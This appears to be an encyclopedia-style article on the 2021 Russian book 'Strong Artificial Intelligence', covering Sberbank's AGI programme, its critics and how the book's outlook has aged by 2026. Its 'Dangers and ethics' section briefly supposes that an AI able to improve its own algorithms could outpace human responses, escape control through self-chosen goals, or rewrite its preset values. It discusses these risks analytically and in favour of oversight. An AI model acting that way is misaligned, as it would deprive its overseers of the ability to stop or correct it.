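# "Strong Artificial Intelligence: On the Approaches to Superintelligence", the 2021 Russian book co-authored by Alexander Vedyakhin

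## How a Russian bank came to back a book on strong AI, 2018–2021

*Strong Artificial Intelligence: On the Approaches to Superintelligence* («Сильный искусственный интеллект: на подступах к сверхразуму») is a 232-page Russian book about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks in general. The Moscow publisher Intellektualnaya Literatura ("Intellectual Literature") issued it in 2021. The most prominent of its several authors is Alexander Vedyakhin, First Deputy Chairman of the board of Sberbank (also called Sber), Russia's largest bank, which the state controls.

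The earliest detailed response to the book was *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* ("The task of creating an Artificial General Intelligence and the problem of consciousness") by David Dubrovsky (2021), a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences. He called the book the first in Russia to survey AGI in depth. His article appeared in its journal's first issue of 2021, so the book was probably out within the first months of that year.

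The book has at least four authors. Smolin and Shen, in *How and why to overcome the barriers between us and AGI*, cite M. S. Burtsev, O. L. Bukhvalov, A. A. Vedyakhin "et al." Those three names are in Russian alphabetical order, so the order does not show who did most. The catalogue entry that Dubrovsky reproduces names only "Alexander Vedyakhin [and others]". The reference list of *Brain Principles Programming* (2022) uses the same short form, with "supermind" for "superintelligence" in the subtitle. None of these citations gives the full list of authors, their positions or who wrote which chapters, so how much of the text Vedyakhin wrote himself remains unknown.

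Vedyakhin, a banker with a degree in world economics, started at Sberbank's Volgograd branch in 1999 as a senior cashier. He became the group's chief risk officer in 2015 and also oversaw its AI laboratory in that role. In June 2018 he rose to First Deputy Chairman under the chief executive, Herman Gref, with AI and machine learning among his responsibilities. He completed a course on the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the same year.

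Gref wrote the book's foreword, and the passages Dubrovsky quotes read like a case for a research programme. Gref writes that most existing systems are narrow and need a person to tune and recheck them. To handle varied problems as well as people do, he argues, machines would have to build cause-and-effect models of their surroundings, navigate different contexts and fit new information into their existing knowledge. He calls AGI the next technological threshold. He also wants work on industrial problems, basic research and education to share common goals, and labels the three in English "Practice–Education–Research". Dubrovsky credits the bank with paying for researchers and computers but does not say who commissioned or paid for the book.

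### Strong, general, narrow, super

Narrow AI, or weak AI, does one task or a limited set of tasks. Its opposite has two names and at least two meanings.

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program has a mind and does not just simulate one. Searle disagreed with the claim. He argued that a person who follows written rules for shuffling Chinese characters could give sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word, and that a computer is in the same position.

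Current Russian usage mostly defines strong AI by what it can do rather than by whether it has a mind. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Artificial Intelligence*, a typical example, defines it as AI that can solve a broad range of problems, ideally all those an adult human can, including drawing logical conclusions and planning its own actions. It uses the term interchangeably with AGI. The Council adds that the line between weak and strong AI shifts over time. As late as early 2016, people believed that playing the board game Go required strong AI, but that March a program from the company DeepMind beat one of the world's best players, and nobody now counts it as strong. Kalyaev, in *How to Measure Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that neither "weak" nor "strong" has a generally accepted definition and proposes measuring the "power" of AI systems numerically instead.

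Dubrovsky stays closer to Searle. He defines strong intelligence as human intelligence, including consciousness, and considers every existing AI weak. He traces "general intelligence" to 1997, the year the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, and says it divides AI systems differently, into those that can adapt to different problems and those that can solve only one. The distinction matters here because the book has "strong" in its title, but its authors define their subject, general AI, without reference to human intelligence.

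"Superintelligence" comes from a different debate. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. By this definition, a machine could be generally intelligent without being superintelligent, and a Go program is neither, even if it plays far better than any human. The Russian translation of Bostrom's book uses «сверхразум», the same word as in the 2021 subtitle. Russian philosophers were reading Bostrom closely at the time. In September 2021 the Center for Consciousness Studies (2021) held a research seminar on his book, covering the threats superintelligence might pose and whether strong AI is possible in principle.

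### The bank's programme

On 10 October 2019 President Vladimir Putin approved by decree a national strategy for developing AI up to 2030. The strategy describes "universal (strong)" AI as a difficult scientific problem and names it as one purpose of longer-range research, but sets no target or date for building it. A few weeks later Putin publicly thanked the strategy's drafters at Artificial Intelligence Journey, a forum that Sberbank organised in Moscow with other companies. More than 5,000 people from 20 countries attended, according to the investment portal Invest in Regions.

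Sberbank was also one of the companies behind the AI Alliance, an industry association formed the same year. The trade outlet PLUSworld (2020) lists the other members as Yandex, MTS, Mail.ru Group, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, and gives the alliance's mission as Russian technological leadership. In 2021, Sber helped found AIRI, an AI research institute in Moscow. Meanwhile, Russian-speaking AGI developers held weekly seminars.

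Sberbank had taken a leading place in Russian AI before the book appeared, and its plans included artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dubrovsky writes that the bank used its own money to build a strong research team and the computing infrastructure for AI and robotics, and that it set up expert councils to discuss the main problems of AGI. He sat in on discussions of an AGI project the bank had proposed. He reports that some prominent specialists there thought better versions of existing methods would be enough, and that bringing in consciousness would only add "solid fog". Dubrovsky argued against them, so his first-hand account of the programme is hardly neutral.

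Albert Efimov also linked the bank and the philosophers. Dubrovsky supervised his dissertation, Efimov (2020), *Философско-методологические основы посттьюринговой интеллектуальной робототехники* ("Philosophical and methodological foundations of post-Turing intelligent robotics"), and Efimov was later general editor of Sber's science yearbook, Efimov, Broitman and colleagues (2023), *Наука в Сбере 2023* ("Science at Sber 2023"). The dissertation's title refers to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which.

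Efimov objects that the game admits only symbols, a point he also made at an international AGI conference in 2020. He argues that Turing in effect built a wall between the machine and the physical world, and that anyone who takes the game as the measure of intelligence will build machines that stay behind it. A post-Turing test would add the physical world and other forms of communication with people. Dubrovsky describes the practical aim as a wider "techno-umwelt". In biology, an umwelt is the part of its surroundings that an animal can sense and act on. Widening a robot's umwelt should also widen the range of actions in which it can succeed. Efimov's objection is a reasonable criticism of what AI researchers measure, but it offers less guidance on how to build the machine, which Dubrovsky tried to provide.

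### Dubrovsky: study consciousness to build AGI

He writes that Russia lags well behind its main competitors, that catching up with them along established lines makes no sense, and that the country needs a breakthrough to a different kind of AI. He sees the obstacle as the method AI took from Turing, which treats intelligence purely as the performance of tasks and leaves out consciousness.

Dubrovsky does not reject functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. He accepts that different physical carriers can hold the same information, so he sees no barrier in principle to reproducing the functions of thought in a machine. He wants functionalism to cover the functions of consciousness too.

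He turns to evolution to explain why consciousness should have functions that an engineer would want. He calls any conscious state, from a sensation to a plan, "subjective reality", as distinct from the unconscious processing beneath it. Single-celled organisms regulated themselves by chemistry. Many-celled animals that moved about in changing surroundings had a harder problem, because each cell ran its own ancient programme but the body had to act as one. In his view, subjective reality evolved as the solution. It gave animals a kind of virtual space for forecasting, planning and trying out actions before performing them, which let them form new skills when conditions changed. Developers of AGI want the same ability to solve problems independently in a wide range of environments.

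Dubrovsky finds more to copy in people. Someone who sees a tree receives the information "in pure form", unaware of the brain activity that produced it, and can then use it at will by shifting attention, imagining or setting a goal. Every conscious state also has two sides, since it represents both an object and itself. At the level of the whole person, this becomes a constant exchange between "I" and "not-I", which Dubrovsky sorts into seven relations. These include relations to outside objects, one's own body, other people, groups, and God or nature as a whole. As evidence that the two sides depend on each other, he cites psychiatric patients who lose the sense that their experiences are their own, and whose perception of outside objects and their own bodies can break down as well.

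A robot has some counterpart to both sides, since it represents its surroundings and monitors its own hardware and software for faults. But Dubrovsky says these processes run separately in a robot, whereas in a person each continually corrects the other. He therefore recommends that philosophers describe the working structures of consciousness precisely enough for engineers to build analogues of them into new cognitive architectures, the overall designs that determine how a system perceives, remembers and decides.

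Dubrovsky does not require the machine to feel anything, and he allows that the functions could exist without subjective experience if someone described the right analogues. Two years earlier, E. A. Bezlepkin (2019) had taken a stricter line in *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial intelligence"), where he concluded that any intelligence, natural or artificial, needs both experience and reflection to work.

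The obvious objection to Dubrovsky is that evolution's route to flexible behaviour need not be the only one. "Strong Artificial Intelligence" argues that narrow systems reached superhuman performance without any of the "strong" qualities, so systems may become more general without them too. Dubrovsky grants that this has weight. He answers that Vedyakhin and his co-authors still expect a general AI to have something like introspection and an image of itself, which are ideas from conscious life, and that they leave these ideas too abstract to guide a design. That criticism seems fair, but it also applies to Dubrovsky, since "I" and "not-I" are no easier to program than introspection. He offers no algorithm, and no experiment to show whether a robot that joins the two does better than one that doesn't. He admits that his proposals are only a rough outline.

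The argument looks weakest where Dubrovsky says that a general agent must understand causes, including how a thought can cause a bodily movement, and that this requires solving the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain how physical processes and experience are connected. Yet people predict each other's actions from thoughts and wishes every day without having solved it.

### Raikov: AGI as a different kind of thing

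A year earlier, Alexander Raikov had argued for a sharper break between existing AI and strong AI, on quite different grounds. In *Слабый vs Сильный искусственный интеллект* ("Weak vs strong artificial intelligence"), Raikov (2020) treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing and denies that strong AI is a later evolutionary stage of existing AI. He places it in an "informal and non-causal phenomenological space" and calls it a kind of opposite to AI. If he is right, improving narrow systems will never produce a general one.

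Raikov proposes solving inverse problems instead of using ordinary computation, and he draws analogies from quantum physics, optics and relativity. Solving an inverse problem means working out causes from their effects, as a medical scanner reconstructs the inside of a body from the rays that pass through it. Such problems often have many solutions or unstable ones, which may be why he thinks they need something beyond formal procedure. He claims that AGI is tens of orders of magnitude more powerful than AI, but that releasing this power would require integrating the two in a special way and including people directly in the process. He adds that elements of AGI already speed up collective creative work many times over.

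Much of this follows from how Raikov defines his terms. If AGI is by definition informal and non-causal, a computer program cannot grow into it, but programs might still come to do everything people do. Go is evidence against a fixed boundary, since a system that everyone classes as weak mastered a task that had seemed to need strong AI. Defenders of a break can reply that Go was still a single task, and that a system could master any number of single tasks without being able to learn the next one unaided. That reply has some force, but it supports only a gap in ability, which better learning methods might close, and not a difference in kind. Raikov's inclusion of people is a further difficulty, because when a group works faster with a machine's help, some or all of the general intelligence may belong to the group.

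## What the book says about strong AI, its timing and its dangers

Dubrovsky's article is the main source for the book's contents because it quotes the book at length with page numbers. The quotations cover the definition of general AI, the qualities such a machine might have, the shortcomings of AI systems at the time and the training of researchers. They include no dated forecast, list of dangers or ethical code, so they don't show what the book says about those subjects.

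### A definition that leaves people out

Vedyakhin and his co-authors use "general AI" to mean AI that can solve a wide range of problems, and they treat whether it has a humanlike mind as a separate question. They consider general AI a separate category from weak and strong AI rather than a stage between them.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* favours two definitions of intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system never knows everything relevant and never has time to consider every option.

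The two definitions don't cover the same machines. Dubrovsky recalls an old complaint that a computer programmed for a thousand tasks can't teach itself the thousand-and-first. Such a computer might do well by Goertzel's definition if its tasks were hard and varied enough, but by Wang's it would have no intelligence, because it never adapts. A rat that learns its way around an unfamiliar building would meet Wang's definition, though few of its goals are complex. Since the book uses both definitions, strong AI would presumably have to start with a wide range of abilities and be able to extend it by learning.

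The book also calls for solutions that would suit people, animals, robots and bots, even on unexplored planets. Bots are pure software, so general AI in this sense needs no body. Efimov, by contrast, wants any test of machine intelligence to include the physical world.

Dubrovsky accepts that such a broad definition is legitimate and thinks it might help people understand human–machine hybrids. But he asks why the book sets aside human intelligence, the only kind that certainly has the properties it is looking for. The book's answer is that descriptions of human intelligence rest on "rather shaky concepts". Its example is Wikipedia's definition, a long list that includes adapting to new situations, sensation, imagination, attention, will and reflection. Dubrovsky objects that Wikipedia is hardly a reliable scientific source, but concedes that it would be hard to build anything from such a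 list. The book concludes that the AGI definition neither includes these abilities nor rejects them, which he finds not entirely clear.

The Wikipedia example proves little, since psychologists have tighter definitions. "Complex" is a vague concept too. Neither Goertzel nor Wang states how hard the goals must be or how many environments a machine must master, so anyone who wanted to test a machine would have to choose the tasks. They would probably choose ones that people find useful or difficult, and so would again be judging the machine by a human standard. Dubrovsky suggests that developers should specify the classes of problem AGI has to handle, since it need not, for example, explain dark energy. This would make the goal easier to test but less general.

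### Does generality need a mind?

Narrow programs have outperformed humans at tasks such as Go. The book concludes from this that AI can become more general without a deliberate move towards strong AI.

Go is rather weak evidence for this. People gave the Go program its goal, the rules and a clear way to tell a win from a loss, and it could then improve over a huge number of games. In an unfamiliar environment, a machine may have to work out for itself what matters and whether its usual method is failing. Introspection could be useful there even if it is useless at Go. Still, people have repeatedly assumed that a task required a humanlike mind, and then a program did it without one. This is a reason to distrust confident claims about what generality requires, but it doesn't show that generality requires nothing new.

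The book still predicts that general AI will have counterparts of some strong qualities, such as introspection and a self-image. It says such an AI might even optimise the algorithms behind its own thinking and reflect more deeply than people do, but need not have a humanlike personality or self-awareness in the philosophical sense. The book also predicts that the AI will show "understanding" of the fields in which it outperforms people, though not necessarily with experiences like ours. Its motives would include something like curiosity and surprise, but engineers need not try to give it every human emotion.

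Dubrovsky welcomes this passage and contrasts it with the book's stronger claim that general AI has nothing to do with human intelligence. Different authors may have written the two passages, but the word "deliberate" partly reconciles them. The authors can expect some mindlike abilities to appear in a general machine while denying that engineers must aim for them. This claim is weaker than it first appears, and it leaves open whether a team building such a machine should design introspection into it or wait for it to emerge from training.

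The book is firmer about emotions, saying that they could be useful in social robots but that even these robots can only simulate feelings, not have them. The definition of general AI doesn't support this claim, since it is neutral about consciousness. The claim would need a separate argument, which the quoted passage doesn't contain.

### What the systems of the time lacked

The book traces the history of AI in stages. Dubrovsky summarises the trend as AI depending less on people and handling a wider range of tasks. The book then assesses existing systems on adaptability, autonomy and integration, and finds that they fall short on all three.

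On adaptation, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* says that every existing system works within a limited set of tasks and conditions and can't teach itself to work in substantially new ones. It grants that programming had become much easier and that systems had become better at learning, but still calls them "programmable".

On autonomy, the book notes that a human operator starts and stops the system, maintains it, sets its goals and chooses how it runs under different conditions. On integration, it says the field had produced separate systems for computer vision, language processing, data analysis and reasoning from stored knowledge. It denies that any of these is intelligent, even in a limited way. This is stricter than the usual label "narrow AI", which implies that a system is intelligent at its own task.

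A delivery robot, for example, might have one component that recognises a closed gate, another that reads the notice on it, and a third that plans the route. If the notice says that the owner has moved next door, the robot needs to connect the three and change its plan. It also needs to adapt if no programmer anticipated that situation. If it has to call an operator to decide whether next door still counts as the right destination, it lacks autonomy.

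Only the complaint about adaptation follows directly from the definitions the authors favour. Needing others for daily care does not make a person less intelligent, so needing an operator is not in itself evidence against a machine's intelligence. Integration concerns how a system works inside, but Goertzel's definition concerns only what it achieves, so a loose collection of parts might meet it if they worked together well enough. The authors therefore seem to be describing a machine they would like to have, one that sets at least some of its own goals, and not just the minimum needed to meet their definitions.

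Anton Kolonin, founder of the AI company Aigents, made similar complaints in a late 2021 review of the state of AI for the Russian International Affairs Council. He reports that at a workshop that September with computational linguists from Sberbank and Google, one participant said of the deepest neural networks that "there is no intelligence there". Kolonin describes these networks as very fast and expensive associative memories, which retrieve stored patterns that resemble the input. He writes that they couldn't adapt to new conditions without manual tuning, or discover new phenomena and connect them into causal models of the world. Gref makes much the same point about causal models in the book's foreword. People from Sberbank contributed to both the book and the workshop, so the agreement is not fully independent.

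### Routes to general AI

Dubrovsky reports that the book examines ways to overcome these difficulties and discusses "proto-AGI" and "narrow AGI" as stages on the way to full AGI. He defines neither term, but narrow AGI presumably means a system that learns in a general way within a single field, such as medicine.

Kolonin's review gives a fuller picture of the approaches that Russian AGI developers were considering at the time. He mentions that a team of Russian-speaking researchers had published a thorough analysis of AGI's prospects. He almost certainly means this book, but the arguments in his review are his own.

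The most visible route was to make neural networks larger. Kolonin notes that in November 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba built M6, a model with 10 trillion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Developers were also training networks on several kinds of data at once. OpenAI's DALL-E learned from pairs of texts and images, and could then draw a scene from a description. Kolonin thought further work on such models could count as the closest approach to AGI so far, because they might eventually have more parameters than the brain has connections, and learn from more kinds of input and more data than any person could take in.

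He doubts the comparison with the brain, however, because it treats each parameter as equivalent to one synapse, a connection between nerve cells. The branches of a nerve cell can process information themselves, and several chemical messengers can act at the same synapse, so the brain may be far more complex than a count of synapses suggests. He adds that the brain uses vastly less energy. The objection about complexity matters for anyone who wants to reproduce human intelligence, but much less for the book's version of general AI, which only has to solve a wide range of problems and need not resemble a brain.

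Kolonin prefers hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems, which store knowledge as explicit statements and apply rules of logic to them. In the vertical design, one of two he describes, neural networks at the bottom process raw sound and images, and a symbolic system above them reasons and makes decisions. A self-driving car of this kind might use a network to turn camera images into the statements "a ball is rolling into the road" and "there is a playground on the left". The symbolic system could then infer that a child may follow the ball, and brake. An engineer could read the chain of inference afterwards, or check the rules before the car went on sale.

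In the horizontal design, both halves hold the same knowledge in different forms. The network reacts quickly, like human intuition, and the logical system works more slowly and explicitly. Kolonin borrows this division from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2 thinking. Each half can act independently and challenge the other, and they share experience as they learn. The network's implicit knowledge should gradually take a form that people can inspect.

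Kolonin estimated that hybrids were about as ready for practical use as deep neural networks had been 10 to 15 years earlier. He still saw them as an opportunity for Russia, partly because a group from Novosibirsk had won a prize for the best cognitive architecture at the AGI 2020 conference. He had a stake in the matter as an architect at SingularityNET, a project Goertzel founded. His examples of suitable symbolic systems include Goertzel's OpenCog and Wang's NARS. The book takes its definitions from Goertzel and Wang, which suggests some sympathy with their school but doesn't establish which route its authors preferred.

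Dubrovsky favours architectures modelled on human thought, and highlights the work of the Russian AI researcher V. K. Finn. Finn's JSM method, named after the philosopher John Stuart Mill, automates a kind of reasoning that Mill described. The program searches for features shared by cases with a given effect, then checks them against cases without it. For example, if all the patients who recovered had received the same drug and none of the others had, the program would list the drug as a possible cause. This partly meets Gref's call for causal models, although a person must first decide which features of each case to record.

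### How soon?

Other researchers attribute only one claim about timing to the book. Smolin and Shen cite it for the statement that AGI has turned from science fiction into a practical goal since about 2017. This claim describes researchers' ambitions, which can change quickly because of money or fashion, and does not predict when AGI will be achieved. The field is older than that, and held its first dedicated conference in 2007.

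Smolin and Shen argue that AGI is feasible, and that the main obstacles include mistaken beliefs, such as that some things can't be automated, that only people can gain new knowledge, and that a machine will never set tasks in line with human needs. They propose to refute these beliefs by breaking apparently unsolvable tasks into steps that an algorithm can perform. Each success would remove one supposed barrier, but a long series of successes could still produce the computer with a thousand programs, unless one of the solved tasks was learning new tasks unaided.

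A more mundane obstacle, according to Vedyakhin and his co-authors, is a shortage of suitable people. They write that current courses produce engineers who can work with existing technologies, but not creative researchers who can make breakthroughs. This fits Gref's demand in the foreword that industry, basic research and education work towards common goals. Dubrovsky agrees in stronger language, and recommends that young engineers study philosophy, great literature and poetry as well as the theory of AI.

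### Dangers and ethics

The book expects that general AI might optimise its own algorithms. It discusses this as a matter of ability, but it also bears on safety. A machine that did this well could become better at making further improvements, and might move from general intelligence to superintelligence faster than people could respond. Bostrom and others had made this possibility central to the debate about AI risk years before the book appeared.

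The other is autonomy. The book treats it as a shortcoming that a person must start and stop the system and set its goals, but having a person who can stop the system makes it safer. Engineers could reduce the need for constant supervision and still keep an off switch, but letting the system choose its own goals is harder to reconcile with human control.

Kolonin was more worried about what people would do with AI. He expected large corporations, and the states that control them, to gain more power to manipulate the public as AI spread into everyday life. He also warned about autonomous weapons, whose behaviour is hard to explain or predict, and called on Russia, the United States and China to agree on a complete ban through the United Nations. He had little hope of a ban while the three were competing. Dubrovsky treated the same competition mainly as a reason for Russia to move faster.

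Smolin and Shen are more concerned with how societies would share the benefits. They write that AGI could speed up progress or deepen inequality, depending on social conditions and accepted ideas of fairness, and that it would be neither useful nor harmful in itself. That may be true of the technology in general, but a particular machine with badly chosen goals could still be dangerous.

The book also includes disagreement about whether to build conscious machines. Kolonin quotes the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, who said in 2018 that researchers should study consciousness to prevent AI from acquiring it. Dubrovsky wants them to study it so that they can copy its functions. These aims could conflict if copying the functions also produces experience.

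Dubrovsky asks developers to consider whether a task is ethically permissible as well as how a machine should perform it. He says the ethical problems of AI need a thorough study of their own, which he doesn't attempt. Kolonin dismisses the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, because in some emergencies every available choice harms somebody. He notes that intuitions about such choices differ between cultures, and proposes that developers load the "core values" of each target market into the system's store of explicit knowledge before they sell it there.

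This would let a country's regulators inspect the values in advance, which they can't easily do with a neural network. But people in a market don't all share the same values, so somebody would have to decide whose to include. The preset values would also need protection from any machine that could rewrite its own algorithms, which Vedyakhin and his co-authors think general AI might well be able to do.

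## How the book was received and how its outlook has aged, 2021–2026

The book drew a small academic response and, it seems, little independent criticism. The known responses come from researchers, some of whom had ties to Sber or to the small circle of Russian AGI developers. There may have been a launch event and newspaper reviews in 2021, but records of them are not easy to find, so the Russian press's reaction is unknown.

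### Who read it

Dubrovsky is the only reader known to have argued with the book at length. He criticised its definition of general AI but not the aim of building it, because he wanted Sberbank's programme to succeed and philosophers to take part in it. A critic who doubted that AGI was possible, or that a state-controlled bank should pursue it, would have asked harder questions, but none is on record.

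Kolonin's praise is difficult to weigh because he may have been praising his own work. The usual citation replaces the names after Vedyakhin's with "et al.", which could include him. He also does not name the book, though there were few others he could have meant.

Vladimir Smolin, of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, has cited the book at least twice. In a joint paper, Smolin and Shen cite it only for the field's change of mood around 2017, and add that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic now treat AGI as a primary objective. They don't discuss the book's definitions or its account of what AI lacked. Their reference list includes a textbook from 2024, so the book was still being cited at least three years after it came out.

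The other citation is in Smolin (2024), *Нейросетевые алгоритмы – передовой край процессов самоорганизации* ("Neural network algorithms as the cutting edge of self-organization processes"). The paper's main proposal is Smolin's own. Situations in the real world rarely repeat, so a machine can't memorise the best action for each one. Chess has the same difficulty, but a chess program knows all the pieces, whereas a machine in the real world keeps encountering new "pieces" and has to pick them out before it can learn how they behave.

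Smolin wants neural networks to do this by subtraction. Suppose a recording mixes a voice and a piano. A network that has already learned the voice reconstructs it from the recording, and the system subtracts the reconstruction. What remains is mostly piano, so a second network can learn the piano much faster than from the mixture. Training has succeeded when subtracting either reconstruction from the recording leaves the other. With many such networks, each modelling one kind of object, a machine could try out actions on its models before taking them, which Smolin compares to thinking. It would also need a control to determine when to stop trying things out and act, and he suggests that this control could serve as an analogue of consciousness.

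Dubrovsky had complained that the book's ideas about introspection were too abstract to guide a design. Smolin's proposal is more concrete, though it covers much less of what Dubrovsky means by consciousness. Its weak point is the first step, because the first network must already be able to recognize the voice. If nobody supplies clean examples of voices, the original problem of deciding what counts as an object remains unsolved.

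Smolin also wrote in 2024 that, by optimistic estimates, strong AI was one to two years away. None of the known quotations from the book includes a date. He thought China was the most likely country to build strong AI, because it had the motive and the scientific and economic means. Those one to two years are now over, or nearly over. The leading models of late 2026 come from American companies, and whether any of them is strong AI depends mostly on the definition.

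HSE, a Russian university, also offers second-year applied mathematics students an elective called *Prolegomena to Strong Artificial Intelligence*, with 80 contact hours in the 2025/2026 academic year. The catalogue entry lists no reading, so it is unclear whether the course uses the book. Vedyakhin and his co-authors had complained that existing courses trained engineers for existing technologies, and a course like this is at least a small step towards what they wanted.

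Few Russian books on the subject seem to have followed. When Gaidar Institute Press published a translation of *Artificial General Intelligence* by the AI researcher Julian Togelius, the Gaidar Institute printed an opinion by one of its researchers, Vladimir Kosarev, who called the book one of the few in Russian that offer a systematic view of AGI. The recommendation is in-house, but a publisher would be unlikely to make that claim if many similar books were available in Russian.

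### Vedyakhin after the book

Russia's national code of ethics for AI appeared in 2021, the same year as the book. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko later credited Vedyakhin's active participation for the code and for a federal AI project that made Sberbank the national centre of competence in the field. The tribute appeared in a birthday column in the newspaper *Kommersant* in February 2022, so it is weak evidence of how much Vedyakhin contributed. Still, it suggests that he helped shape the rules for an industry in which his own bank was a leading company.

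In the spring of 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand sanctioned Vedyakhin and Gref over the war in Ukraine.

Vedyakhin told a panel discussion, probably in the middle of that year, that the "super-trend" in AI was "3M": mega-transformers (very large neural networks of the type behind modern language models), multimodality and multitasking. As an example of multitasking, he appears to have cited Gato, a DeepMind system from May 2022 that could handle about 600 tasks.

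He also gave an example from Sberbank, which had taken a network that could sing, draw and recognise pictures, given it a minimum of financial training, and used it to predict which customers were likely to repay their loans. He said its forecasts were on average 10% better than those of networks trained only on finance. If so, learning one kind of task had helped with a quite different one, which people hoping for general AI would want to see. But he didn't describe the test. The general network may have been much larger than the financial ones, in which case its size could explain the result and the singing and drawing might have contributed nothing. People had also chosen the new task and trained the network for it, so it had not learned to predict repayment on its own.

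Vedyakhin and his co-authors had worried in the book about what students learned. On the same panel, Alexander Kuleshov, then president of the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, raised concerns about the number of AI specialists and their pay. His institute produced 140 to 150 a year, which he called a drop in the ocean, and Western companies could offer them far more money. Vedyakhin agreed that Sberbank couldn't compete with Google on salaries.

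By the time Vedyakhin spoke to Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters at the AI Journey forum, most likely in November 2025, he was discussing AI in terms of national power. He compared AI to a nuclear project and said that countries with their own large language models were forming a new "nuclear club". He counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI. He argued that Russia needed at least two or three original models, rather than retrained foreign ones, because public services, healthcare and education handle confidential data that must not be uploaded to a foreign system.

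The argument about data is reasonable, but it doesn't need the nuclear comparison. A hospital could keep its records in Russia by running a foreign model with freely available parameters on its own computers. The model could still have hidden flaws, or the hospital could lose access to future versions, and these are better reasons for wanting an original model. Sberbank also builds such models, so it stands to gain if the state decides to accept only Russian ones.

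Vedyakhin said that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing power, partly because of sanctions, and that the gap would probably grow. Kolonin had warned in 2021 that Russia couldn't hope for global leadership while it lagged in very large neural networks, and that it needed its own software, computing equipment and training data. Four years later the lag remained, and Vedyakhin presented modest spending as an advantage. He said that returns on AI infrastructure were "either very distant or not visible at all" and that Russia was immune to an AI bubble because it had not overinvested. He could be right about both AI's importance and its poor returns, since a technology can matter enormously to states and still lose money for the companies that build it. But if AI really is comparable to nuclear weapons, a poor financial return is not much of a reason for a state to hold back.

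Vedyakhin made his most direct comment on AGI since the book in July 2026, in an interview with the Chinese outlet GeekPark at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. According to *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), the AI Alliance's press release about the interview, he said that models still couldn't set their own goals, "so the task here is not a race for AGI". He said the task was practical AI under what the alliance calls "controlled autonomy".

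According to the release, Sber issued its first fully autonomous loan to a corporate client at the end of 2025, with no employee involved between application and decision. Agents were already negotiating with suppliers and completing some purchases. The Russian stand featured GigaNetwork, a platform on which agents from different companies negotiate with each other, and GigaAgent, which the alliance calls "self-developing". The release doesn't give the size of the loan or any error rates, and since Sber belongs to the alliance, this is the company's own account of its products.

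Vedyakhin wants control to depend on how serious a mistake would be. Booking the wrong ticket costs little, a bad loan costs many times more, and in healthcare or a complex production chain he considers the potential harm too great. He thinks agents should move into critical infrastructure only after they have built up a record of reliability on routine tasks. This is a sensible minimum, but reliability on routine tasks may not predict reliability in emergencies. If an agent completes 10,000 routine orders without a serious error, one can be fairly confident that its rate of serious errors on such orders is below about 3 in 10,000. But if none of those orders resembled a power failure, they provide almost no evidence of how the agent would behave during one.

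The book lists dependence on a human operator among the shortcomings of existing AI, and in the foreword Gref calls AGI the next technological threshold. In 2026 Vedyakhin treated the same dependence as a reason to work on something else. This is a change of emphasis at Sber, but not necessarily a change of mind for Vedyakhin, because nobody knows which parts of the book he wrote. Sber expects to fall further behind in computing power. That helps explain the change, because it gives the bank good reason to avoid a race that computing power may decide.

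### Its diagnosis in 2026

The AI Alliance published a ten-year forecast in November 2025, *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* ("Horizons of artificial intelligence"). It draws on 21 group sessions and 32 long interviews, and more than 270 researchers from 36 countries took part. One of its ten chapters covers "elements of AGI". The contributors agree that the definition of AGI is still unsettled. They expect several lines of research to converge gradually rather than in one leap, and they don't say when AGI will arrive. For the next three to five years they expect the fastest progress in agents and in continual learning, where a system keeps learning after release. They expect hybrids of neural networks and logic to come later, along with models of the brain.

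The book's complaint about integration has become outdated faster than its other two, about adaptation and autonomy. The book saw separate systems, whereas the AI Alliance's forecasters assume that one large model can underlie a robot's perception and planning. The remaining difficulty they describe is physical, since skills a robot learns in a simulator often fail in the real world.

They also regard hybrid AI as already partly here, because companies routinely let models look up documents and call other programs. Counting this as a success for Kolonin's preferred route would stretch the term "hybrid AI", since fetching a document is not reasoning by rules of logic.

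A neural network that writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, with a symbolic program checking every step, is closer to what he had in mind. Nobody then has to rely on the network's reasoning alone.

The forecasters name verifiable reasoning as the first challenge on the way to AGI. In mathematics, a formal check of this kind can largely meet that challenge. It is harder to meet in medicine and law, two of the fields that most concerned them. For example, nobody has a formal language in which a computer could check that a diagnosis is right.

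On adaptation, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* stated that every existing system worked within a limited set of tasks. The forecasters list ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the agents that followed it among the biggest influences on AGI research in the past five years. A single model could now hold a conversation, use other software and work through a problem in steps, so it was no longer narrow in any ordinary sense.

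The best models of 2026 do well by one of the book's two favoured definitions, Goertzel's, because they achieve complex goals across a wide range of work. The other, Wang's, requires adaptation, which success at many kinds of work can't establish. A model might succeed at an unfamiliar project by working out something new, or because its training data included thousands of similar ones. The forecasters wrote in 2025 that models couldn't extend their abilities efficiently to new fields without costly retraining, which could also erase what they already knew. This is the old complaint about the computer with a thousand programs, even though models can now do a very long list of tasks. The forecasters want "learning without forgetting", so that a system could learn a client's methods and still remember them days later, along with everything it knew before.

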